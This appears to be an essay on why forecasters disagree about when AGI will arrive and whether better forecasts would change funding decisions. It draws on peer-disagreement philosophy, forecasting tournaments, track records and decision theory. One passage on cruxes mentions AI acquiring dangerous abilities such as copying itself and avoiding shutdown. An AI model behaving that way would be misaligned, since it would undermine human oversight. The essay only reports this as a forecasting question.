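In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people who may start with different priors. Both see the same endless series of observations and update by Bayes' rule, and neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks has some chance of happening. Each should then be certain that their forecasts of everything still to come will eventually become arbitrarily close. Statisticians call this the merging of opinions.

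The condition about zero probabilities is easy to meet, since it excludes only people who have completely ruled out something that others take seriously. The difficulty is that "eventually" can mean a long time. Ana and Ben converge slowly even though Ben started with odds of 1 to 4 on the trend model. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 1,000 would also meet the condition. After five pieces of evidence that each doubled the odds, they would still give the trend model only a 3% chance of being right, and they would need ten to reach about even odds. For any deadline, some starting odds that meet the condition would keep the disagreement going past it.

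Early disagreement may not matter much for repeated events such as rain. Two weather forecasters who begin with different models can check them against thousands of days, and they make most of their decisions after learning from the early ones. But Ana and Ben need a forecast for a single event. Once 2030 is over, both will know whether AGI has arrived, so their probabilities will both be 0% or both be 100%. The theorem would hold even if they stayed 21 points apart until the last week of December, but they would have chosen their projects long before then.

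Future agreement also doesn't settle what the evidence supports now, so it can't show whether Ana or Ben has weighed today's evidence correctly. The philosopher of science John Earman, whom Titelbaum and Kopec quote, complained that long-run convergence can't explain why scientists already agree about the evidence they have.

### What Ana should do about Ben

So far the question has been whether Ana and Ben could both be rational before they compare forecasts. What they should do afterwards is a separate question. Philosophers usually discuss this second question in terms of "epistemic peers", people who know the evidence and arguments equally well and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias.

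On the conciliatory view, Ana should move her forecast towards Ben's. People have incomplete evidence and don't always respond to it well. *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) argues that a rational person allows for both failings, and that a peer's disagreement is an opportunity to do so. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends a strong version of the conciliatory view, the equal weight view, on which people should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own.

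The view is very plausible in simple cases. Kelly (2010) describes two people with equally good eyesight who watch a close horse race and disagree about which horse won. Both should suspend judgement until they learn more. If Ana and Ben likewise averaged their forecasts, both would be at 30.5%. Ben would then expect 9.7 units from the slow project and switch to the quick one.

One objection is that the conciliatory view seems to undermine itself. Philosophers disagree about how to respond to disagreement, and many of them regard their opponents as peers. A conciliatory philosopher should therefore move towards the opposing view and become less conciliatory. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that fully conciliatory views fail for this reason. He recommends being conciliatory on many subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement. This exception wouldn't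 affect Ana and Ben, who disagree about AGI, though it may look convenient.

On the steadfast view, which Kelly defended in 2006, Ana may keep her forecast if she has weighed the evidence properly. She doesn't have to think she is generally a better forecaster than Ben, because one of two equally good forecasters can do better on a particular question, just as one of two equally good chess players can win a particular game. Kelly also argues that the original evidence still counts after people disagree about it. If that evidence really supports Ana's conclusion, and her opinion and Ben's deserve equal weight as further evidence, the two opinions offset each other and the original evidence still favors her conclusion.

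Kelly's argument doesn't depend on permissivism. In his 2006 paper, which of two people is more reasonable usually depends on whose conclusion the shared evidence actually supports. (Kelly did reject uniqueness in a later debate with White, which he summarises in *Online Papers*.)

Elga's main objection to the steadfast view is that it leads to absurd conclusions over many disagreements. Suppose Ana and Ben compare their answers to a hundred questions, and Ana sides with herself whenever they differ. Without checking a single answer, she could conclude that Ben had made most of the mistakes and that she was therefore the better forecaster. Kelly can reply that Ana is entitled to side with herself only when she has in fact weighed the evidence better. But those cases may feel exactly the same to her as cases in which Ben has weighed it better, so this advice is hard for her to use.

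How far to move depends partly on what a person learns from the disagreement. In another version of the Reasoning Room, each person reports a probability of either 90% or 10%. Someone at 90% already knows that at least one other person may rationally disagree, and Titelbaum and Kopec think that this is no reason to change. But suppose that person then picks one of the other nine at random and finds that their probability is 10%. The chance of picking someone who disagrees was 1 in 9 if the first person is right, because only one of the nine disagrees, and 100% if the first person is wrong, because all nine do. The two possibilities are now equally likely, because 0.9 × 1/9 and 0.1 × 1 are both 0.1, so the first person should drop to 50%.

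This example also shows that permissivists can be conciliatory. Kelly (2010) asked why two people should revise their opinions if both already accept that either opinion is reasonable. In the Reasoning Room, two people who disagree should revise because meeting gives them new evidence about how many people disagree, even though neither has reasoned badly.

Ana can't do a similar calculation. She already knew how widely AGI forecasts vary, so Ben's 20% hardly surprises her, and she doesn't know how often people who reason as he does are right. It seems reasonable for her to become somewhat less confident in her weights. But under either the conciliatory or the steadfast view, she can't calculate how much less confident to be without first deciding how reliable she and Ben are.

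### What the first step needs

The sceptical argument doesn't depend on permissivism being true. Ana and Ben may both be rational if it is. If uniqueness is true instead, at least one of them has weighed the evidence wrongly, but that helps a funder only if somebody can show who. Schoenfield's point about independent reasons therefore matters more to the argument than whether permissivism or uniqueness is true. If defenders of uniqueness can't show that their standards are correct without relying on those same standards, a correct weighting could exist and still be of no use to anyone choosing a project.

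If uniqueness is true, Ana and Ben have a correct answer to look for and a better reason to keep arguing. But an argument about which project to fund shouldn't depend on whether uniqueness is true, since Schoenfield's *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?* suggests that on some views the dispute over uniqueness is close to merely verbal.

The first step requires only that people who share their evidence and correct their obvious mistakes still give the models different weights, so it can be stated without the word "rational". The second step must then establish that nobody can show whose weights are right.

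But showing that some weights are wrong is easier than finding the right ones, and it may be enough to settle a decision. Permissivists still think some weightings are unacceptable. Suppose somebody convinced Ana and Ben that the model based on past inventions deserves no weight at all. If each kept the same ratio between the other two weights, Ana's forecast would rise to 45% and Ben's to 30%. They would still be 15 points apart, with no way of settling who was right. But Ben would now expect only 9.8 units from the slow project, so both would choose the quick one.

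## Whether discussion and track records narrow the gap

The second step of the sceptical argument is that nothing available before AGI arrives settles who weighs the evidence correctly. This may be false in practice, because people who disagree might converge after hearing each other's reasons at length, or their past forecasts might show whose judgement deserves more trust. Researchers have tested both possibilities, though mostly with forecasts of catastrophe rather than of when AGI will arrive.

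### Months of argument

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, explained their reasons to one another and could earn money by persuading others. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), few participants changed their minds. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

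The format may partly explain why participants held to their views. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Participants later complained about arguing with anonymous users in slow comment threads, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback.

The institute's next study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), was a fairer test. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 22 people with opposing views read, wrote and talked on video calls. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by the effective altruism community. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

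*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025) describes a study in which sceptics and people concerned about AI risk debated the issue and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The debate explains little of even this change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result either, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

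Scientists who disagree about other subjects don't reliably change each other's minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had done research with an opponent. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What the disagreement was about

Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, a question that resembles an AGI forecast. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. But the groups expected very different consequences. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some of that 405-year gap may come from the question's wording, which left unclear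 whether AI would count as the main force if people simply took its advice.

The groups' forecasts were also closer over a longer time horizon. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The concerned group put most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly. A large part of their apparent disagreement about danger was therefore about timing.

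Participants also searched for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a representative pair of participants, learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

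Individual changes can be larger than that average. In one of the study's illustrations, a concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The probability-weighted average is still 25%, as Bayes' rule requires, because a person who expected to end up lower should already have lowered their estimate. Each participant can therefore expect the gap to narrow only because they expect the other person to move. A small expected change is normal between people who disagree strongly, and it doesn't rule out a large change if the answer surprises one of them.

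Most of the gap came from broader assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations. Eight weeks of argument barely changed these differences in how the groups weighed evidence, though sceptics who are waiting for a demonstration can still change their minds if they see one.

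### Answers that change with the wording

Some disagreement comes from how a question is worded, not from how people weigh evidence. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews the first of several surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues, which 352 researchers who publish at leading AI conferences answered in 2016. The median forecast for when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061, but for every *occupation* it was 2138. Grace had intended these as two ways of asking the same question.

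In later surveys, the two medians were still 104 years apart in 2022 and 69 years apart in 2023, according to figures reported by Sarma and colleagues. Wording can have an even larger effect on members of the public. When the tournament's organisers asked the public to state the chance of human extinction as odds instead of a percentage, the estimates were about a million times lower.

Alexander suspects that many of the researchers had never thought about the question in those terms and answered on the spot. If so, surveys are weaker evidence for the sceptical argument than they appear. Ana and Ben disagree because each has a settled way of weighing the models. A respondent whose answer moves by 77 years when the wording changes from "task" to "occupation" doesn't have a settled view, and could give a more consistent answer after some thought.

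The same surveys show how a good record can mislead. In 2016, the researchers also predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. By the time Alexander checked, six had come earlier than the median prediction and six were late or overdue, so the group looked almost perfectly calibrated. Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with mostly different researchers. This time nine milestones came early and none came late, and eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% confidence ranges. Some had already happened before the survey. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after it, although the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

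Alexander's explanation is that people tend to choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current date. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for a typical milestone moved three years later. For a milestone reached in 2023, a forecast of "about seven years away" was accurate in 2016 but wrong by about six years in 2022.

### Whom to trust before AGI arrives

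Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI itself. In their review, Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. They also found that much of the disagreement remains even when people agree on a definition of AGI. AI researchers know the technology but have little practice at forecasting, while superforecasters have that practice but know less about the technology. Sarma and colleagues found no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

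The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers so far. Four were about AI's performance on difficult tests, where progress was faster than either the experts or the superforecasters had expected. On average, the experts had given the actual results a 24.6% chance, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

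By Bayes' rule, a funder who had trusted the two groups equally would, after one result like this, trust the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or about 79% to 21%. It would be a mistake to multiply in the other three results as well, because all four reflect the same rapid improvement in AI and are far from independent. Doing so would raise the odds to about 65 to 1.

The superforecasters were more accurate on some other questions. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts predicted $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts may expect fast progress in their own fields, which would explain why they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. Across all scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current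 trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' short-term accuracy with their views about long-term risk and found that all the correlations were close to zero. A funder who listened only to the most accurate participants would therefore still hear the same range of opinions about the rest of the century.

### Eighteen months of AI progress

Recent forecasts give the best evidence that track records can separate good judgement from bad. In October 2026, Todd compared predictions by superforecasters, AI experts, the public, company leaders and himself with what happened over the previous 18 months. Many of the predictions came from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he joined in August 2025.

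| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
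| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still much too low. He concluded that the superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, which many readers had considered extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts, since events had moved 70–90% as fast as in its scenario.

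The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though full validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts on the institute's panel had given it an 81% chance by 2040, and another quarter only 30%. If the September result holds up, that disagreement, which looked as if it might last 15 years, ended after about one.

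Todd's comparison is informal. He chose which forecasts to include, the groups didn't all answer the same questions, and company leaders' public statements are often vague enough to score generously. His conclusion that almost everyone was too slow is a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed another set of forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were fairly close on a test of computer use, where they predicted 60% and the result was 72.6%, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

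Slow forecasts also did well on some economic questions. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. In an earlier tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting site, forecasters underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated the growth of computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. Revenue is a clear exception, since it has grown faster than almost anyone predicted. Still, most definitions of AGI refer to paid work, and the evidence that fast forecasts were right comes mainly from tests.

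### Forecasters who changed their minds

Several well-known forecasters have revised their dates, not always in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030, and that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described AGI as "a decade away". Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved back towards earlier dates in the following months.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues explained why. New results from METR had led them to think that the length of software task AI could complete was doubling every four months (Kokotajlo) or four and a half (Lifland), instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for AI to take over coding. He had required it to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Unlike the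 doubling time, which is close to a measurement, this requirement is a judgement, and another forecaster could have used the same system and kept it at three years.

Revisions in both directions are a good sign, because someone who follows Bayes' rule shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go. This is also why the concerned participant's average stayed at 25%. Large groups have done worse by this standard. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and Grace's main estimate moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Each year without AGI should by itself push a median later, because the earliest dates drop out. A long run of moves toward earlier dates suggests that these groups had been reacting too weakly to the evidence, although changes in who answered may also have contributed.

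Todd describes this kind of error in his own forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last or whether the older, slower trend would return, so he often predicted something halfway between. The acceleration lasted, and by the end of the year he had responded to that evidence by giving more weight to the faster trend, and his forecasts became more accurate.

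### How far short-term success should move the weights

Todd had to choose between two trends that predicted different results for the following year. AGI forecasters often disagree about models that predict much the same results for the next year but very different ones for the next decade. Past results can't show which model is better if the models predicted those results equally well.

Suppose Ana and Ben start from their original weights and look back at the past 18 months. They agree that progress as fast as this had a 60% chance under the trend model and a 20% chance under the model based on past inventions. Ben's update also depends on how likely such progress was under his bottleneck model, which he weights at 40%. If the bottlenecks should have slowed AI down by now, that chance might have been only 10%. Bayes' rule then raises Ben's weight on the trend model from 20% to 50%, and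 his probability of AGI by the end of 2030 from 20% to 34%. He would expect 9.2 units from the slow project and switch to the quick one.

But Ben may have been thinking of bottlenecks that come later, such as in jobs where it's hard to check the AI's work. His bottleneck model would then have predicted fast progress on tests just as confidently as the trend model. In that case, his forecast rises only to 25%, and he keeps the slow project. Ben can't fairly choose between these versions of his model after seeing the results, so it matters whether he wrote down beforehand what he expected the bottlenecks to do.

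A model that is vague about when a bottleneck will arrive also loses credibility if progress continues, but more slowly. Suppose it predicts a slowdown within the next 15 years, with an equal chance of it starting in each of ten 18-month periods. If the first period passes without a slowdown, that rules out one of the ten possibilities, so the model's weight relative to a model that predicted no slowdown falls by a tenth. After five such periods, or seven and a half years, its relative weight has halved.

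Good short-term forecasters may also lose their advantage on questions about AGI timelines. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on conventional questions, but Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds. The same uncertainty applies to human forecasters. A funder can sensibly give more weight to forecasters with good records on AI, but nobody has measured how much more weight they should get on a question about AGI.

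Technical experts can settle some of the remaining disagreement by finding out whether test questions leaked into an AI's training data, how quickly computing power is growing, and whether a system's skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Sarma and colleagues think testing unfamiliar tasks would be especially informative for models that cost $10 billion or more to train. Ben's position would be stronger if such models still failed at these tasks, and Ana's would be stronger if they succeeded.

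Other parts of the disagreement are harder to resolve through discussion and track records. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes over whether AGI will transform society depend mostly on beliefs about history and technological change. Fisher and Severini discuss the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who accepts that every individual technology eventually levels off but thinks a new one always takes over, so that progress as a whole keeps accelerating. An engineer may know when today's chips will reach their limits but has no special authority on whether something better will always replace them, which is a question about the history of technology. Fisher and Severini also cite the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated in the 1900s from the growth of coal production and expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

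People can still check the predictions that follow from beliefs of this sort. Anyone who expected AI to stall in 2025 because technologies usually level off was wrong about the timing and should now give that reasoning less weight. Evidence can therefore correct the weights, but only slowly, so the second step is true only in a weaker form. Evidence can discredit some weightings years before AGI arrives, as it did with Todd's halfway forecasts, but it is unlikely to make careful people agree on a single number by the time they have to choose.

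## When a small difference in probability changes the best choice

Ana and Ben will probably still disagree when they have to choose their projects. The third step of the sceptical argument is that a disagreement like theirs, or a smaller one, can change which choice is best. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can show when this happens and how much worse a wrong choice is than the best one.

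### The switching probability

An option's expected value is the average of what it could yield, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The quick project's expected value is the 10 units it always yields. If p is the probability of AGI by the end of 2030, which would reduce the slow project's 14 units to nothing, the slow project's expected value is

(1 − p) × 14 + p × 0 = 14 × (1 − p)

The two projects are equally good when 14 × (1 − p) = 10, which gives a switching probability of p = 2/7, or about 28.6%. Anyone with a higher probability, such as Ana at 41%, should take the quick project, and anyone with a lower one, such as Ben at 20%, should take the slow project.

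Doctors face the same problem when deciding whether to treat someone who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) discusses Pauker and Kassirer's formula for this decision. A doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is how much the treatment helps a sick patient and H is how much it harms a healthy one. Taking the quick project is like giving the treatment. It gains 10 units if AGI arrives by the end of 2030 and gives up 4 if it doesn't, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 10/4), or 2/7 again.

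The switching probability depends only on the payoffs, which are also estimates. If the slow project yielded 17 instead of 14, the switching probability would be just over 41%, and Ana would join Ben in choosing it. If it yielded only 12, the switching probability would be about 17%, and both would choose the quick project. Their 21-point disagreement leads to different choices only if the slow project's yield is between 12.5 and about 16.9. A funder who can't settle which forecast is better may therefore learn more by examining the projects more closely.

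The switching probability also depends on a person's values. Djulbegovic and colleagues extend the formula to patients who care more about a treatment's harms than its benefits, or the reverse. Someone who minded missing the slow project's 4 extra units twice as much would set H at 8. Their switching probability would be 44%, so they would choose the slow project even with Ana's forecast.

The formula also requires the payoffs to be independent of the probability, and it is easy to break this rule by accident. Suppose the slow project would yield 20 if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030. Its manager assumes a 30% chance of AGI by then and reports the average payoff, 14. If Ana multiplies 14 by 0.59, she gets 8.26 and rejects the project, but she has counted the risk of early AGI twice. She should have multiplied 20 by 0.59, which gives 11.8.

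### How much a wrong choice costs

A difference of one percentage point can change the best choice. At 28% the slow project is worth 14 × 0.72 = 10.08, slightly more than the quick one, but at 29% it is worth 14 × 0.71 = 9.94, slightly less. The third step of the sceptical argument therefore holds even when forecasters almost agree.

But the same numbers show that such a mistake costs very little. Someone who takes the slow project when the right probability is 29% gives up 0.06 units on average, or 0.6% of what the quick project yields. In general, the expected loss from choosing wrongly is the difference between the two expected values:

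loss = |14 × (1 − p) − 10| = 14 × |p − 2/7|

The loss is therefore 14 times the distance between the right probability and the switching probability. It is less than half a unit for any probability between 25% and 32%. This is an average loss, but someone who takes the slow project actually ends up either 10 units worse off or 4 units better off than with the quick one.

Many economic decisions have a similarly wide margin for error. The economist David Pannell gives an example in *Flat-earth economics* (2006). In one part of Western Australia, farmers with acidic soil would make the most profit by spreading 2.7 tonnes of lime per hectare, but any amount from 1.8 to 4.3 tonnes would bring them within 5% of that profit. Pannell argues that economists pay too much attention to finding the exact optimum and too little to how wide the good range is. Farmers have an advantage over Ana and Ben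 because they can adjust the amount gradually. Near the best amount, the loss is very small, though doubling the error roughly quadruples it. Ana and Ben have to pick one project or the other, so their loss grows in direct proportion to the distance.

A 21-point gap leads to larger losses than a one-point gap. By Ana's probability, Ben's choice is worth 8.26 units, 1.74 less than the 10 he could have had. By Ben's probability, Ana's choice is worth 10 units, 1.2 less than the 11.2 she could have had. Each thinks the other is giving up more than a tenth of the value they could expect. A funder who averaged the two forecasts to get 30.5% would expect Ben's choice to lose only 0.27 units.

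### When small errors become expensive

The loss formula is less reassuring when the stakes are very large. For any choice between two options like these, the formula multiplies the distance from the switching probability by B + H, which is 14 in Ana and Ben's case. Suppose an emergency plan costs 10 units and would prevent a loss of 1,000 if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. B + H is then 1,000, the switching probability is 1%, and each percentage point of distance from it adds 10 units to the expected loss from the wrong choice. Ana and Ben would both choose the plan, since their forecasts are far above 1%. But for people whose forecasts are 0.5% and 3%, a gap of two and a half points would matter a great deal, because only the second person would choose the plan.

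Some people conclude from examples like this that governments should always plan for early AGI, because preparing too little does so much more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues object that preparation also does harm that is hard to see, such as when a badly designed rule keeps people from starting research, and that this reasoning could justify almost any amount of precaution. If including hidden harms raised the plan's cost from 10 units to 300, the switching probability would rise to 30%. Ana and Ben would disagree again, with much more at stake. Going without the plan would lose 110 units by Ana's probability, and adopting it would lose 100 by Ben's.

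A close choice can also matter more when one option is irreversible. Suppose someone whose forecast is 29% could start the slow project and switch to the quick one a year later, losing 1 unit, but couldn't leave the quick project after starting it. Over the year, they expect to learn something that will move their forecast to either 15% or 43%, with equal chances. At 15% they would continue with the slow project, which would then be worth 11.9 units. At 43% they would switch and get 9. Starting with the slow project is therefore worth 10.45 units on average, 0.45 more than committing to the quick one now. The simple comparison, which ignored the chance to switch, had put the quick project 0.06 ahead.

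Small losses also add up when many people make the same error. Suppose the evidence supports a 35% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, but a thousand people with the same two options all rely on a published forecast of 25%. They all take the slow project, and each loses 0.9 units on average, for a total of 900. If their errors had been independent, some would have estimated a probability above 28.6% and chosen correctly. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

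### What perfect foresight is worth

If a wrong choice is expensive, it may be worth paying to learn more before choosing. The value of information is how much better a person can expect to do by learning something first. In a 1966 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984), Ronald Howard calculated this value by imagining a clairvoyant who always tells the truth. A study of a question is worth at most what a person would pay the clairvoyant for the answer.

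Suppose a clairvoyant offered to tell Ana whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2030. She expects a yes with probability 41%, in which case she would take the quick project and get 10, and otherwise she would take the slow project and get 14. Her expected value with the clairvoyant is 0.41 × 10 + 0.59 × 14 = 12.36. Without the clairvoyant she expects 10, so the answer is worth 2.36 units to her. The same calculation for Ben gives 13.2 − 11.2 = 2.0 units.

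You can also get these figures by multiplying the chance that a choice is wrong by the number of units missed if it is. Ana's quick project has a 59% chance of being the wrong choice, in which case she would miss 4 units. Ben's slow project has a 20% chance of being wrong, in which case he would miss 10.

Foresight is worth the most, about 2.86 units, to someone exactly at the switching probability. As a forecast moves away from that point in either direction, the person's current choice becomes more likely to be right, so foresight is less likely to improve it. Foresight would be worth only 0.5 units at 5% and 0.2 units at 95%. *Testing and Treating Women after Unsuccessful Conservative Treatments for Overactive Bladder*, an economic evaluation of bladder tests, found the same pattern, with the value of perfect information spiking where the best testing strategy changed.

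Foresight is worth the most at the switching probability, even though a wrong choice matters least there. The two projects are equally good on average at that point, so it hardly matters whether someone's forecast is 28% or 29%. But one project will still turn out better than the other by 4 or 10 units, depending on what happens. The clairvoyant reveals which of these results to expect, which is far more informative than a one-point correction to the forecast.

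Howard's own example shows that information can remove a lot of uncertainty and still be worth little. A company is bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or its competitors' lowest bid. The range of possible competing bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, yet learning the lowest competing bid is worth 27 times as much as learning the costs. Knowing the competing bid lets the company decide whether to win the contract, but it can't do much if it knows only its costs. Learning its costs is worthwhile on average, but in about 22% of cases it would leave the company worse off.

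### What an imperfect forecast is worth

No real study of AGI timelines is perfectly reliable. Suppose a study's forecast is either that AGI will arrive by the end of 2030 or that it won't, and the study is equally reliable in both cases. The table shows how many units the study is worth to Ana, to Ben and to someone at the switching probability.

| How often the study is right | Ana (41%) | Ben (20%) | Someone at 28.6% |
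|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.14 |
| 80% | 1.07 | 0.96 | 1.71 |
| 90% | 1.71 | 1.48 | 2.29 |
| 100% | 2.36 | 2.00 | 2.86 |

A study that is right 60% of the time wouldn't help Ana or Ben decide, because neither answer would change their choice. If its answer were that AGI won't arrive by then, Ana's probability would fall from 41% to 32%, which is still above the 28.6% below which she would switch to the slow project. A second, independent study with the same answer would lower it to 24% and she would switch, so two studies can be useful together even if neither is useful alone.

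Ana may also misjudge how accurate a study is. If she thinks it is right 80% of the time but the true figure is 60%, she may change projects when she shouldn't.

*How important are accurate AI timelines* makes a similar calculation for a funder deciding how quickly to spend money on reducing AI risks. The funder is unsure whether to believe a short-timelines model, with a median of 2027, or a medium-timelines model, with a median of 2039. The calculation measures success by the probability that the arrival of AGI goes well, with later success counting for less.

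If the short-timelines model is right, the best spending plan for it scores 0.213 and the best plan for medium timelines scores 0.178, so someone certain of medium timelines would gain about 20% by becoming certain of short ones. If the medium-timelines model is right, changing from certainty in short timelines to certainty in medium ones would raise the score from 0.127 to 0.172, a gain of about 35%. People who are wrongly confident in short timelines gain more from being corrected because they would otherwise spend their money too early and lose the returns from saving it.

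If the funder's confidence in one of the two models changes by a smaller amount, less than 10 percentage points, revising the plan brings little or no gain in the spending model. The exact figures depend on inputs that the spending model's author calls guesses, but the pattern makes sense because a funder can adjust a spending plan gradually, much as a farmer adjusts the amount of lime. Pannell's journal article *Flat Earth Economics* (2006) concludes that information that only refines such a decision is often worth little.

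### Is more forecasting a waste of effort?

Someone can think that forecasts are useful but that people should stop producing more of them because the next hour or dollar would do more good spent on something else.

Emrik (2022), in *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, criticised a prize of up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed a philanthropic fund's probabilities about AI, including the probability of AGI by 2043. Emrik worried that the prize would draw people away from making AI safe, and suspected that the choice between safety strategies depends less on when AGI will arrive than on whether the strategies would work. For example, a timeline forecast could not make the slow project the better choice if that project were bound to fail.

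One reader replied that new probabilities could be worth a lot to this fund, which might redirect almost all its money in response. Emrik accepted that the details of a particular case would usually outweigh general arguments. The value of information does depend on such details, since the same study can be worth nothing to Ana and something to someone whose probability is 28.6%.

The argument resumed in 2026 with *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, by a former top forecaster on the prediction site Manifold. According to the post, the effective altruism community has spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, mostly on platforms and tools, without making demonstrably better decisions. The author thinks people should start with a problem, then ask whether forecasting would help solve it.

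The head of the Forecasting Research Institute, who has an obvious interest in defending forecasting, replied in *Comment on Forecasting is way overrated* that forecasts have informed AI companies' safety policies and US national security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. In one public example, participants in the institute's 2022 tournament predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, which helped persuade the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to fund better tests. The institute's head also admits that forecasting research has had far less impact than they hoped, and that it is still hard to identify who forecasts AI accurately.

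The critic is right to ask about decisions. If $100 million had bought much valuable information, we would expect to find more public examples by now, even allowing for confidentiality. The tests are an example of a forecast changing a decision, but we would need more evidence to show that the new decision was better. But past spending covered many subjects besides AGI, and a poor average return doesn't prove that every further project would be a waste. Coefficient Giving has taken a middle course, closing its Forecasting Fund in March 2026 but still making key forecasting grants through other funds.

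Businesses have a similar problem with forecasts of sales and demand. In a simulation published in the journal *Foresight* in 2023, Johann Robette found that more accurate forecasts don't guarantee higher profits and that companies waste much of the effort they put into improving accuracy. Robette and a co-author have since suggested ways to identify which forecasts are most likely to be worth improving.

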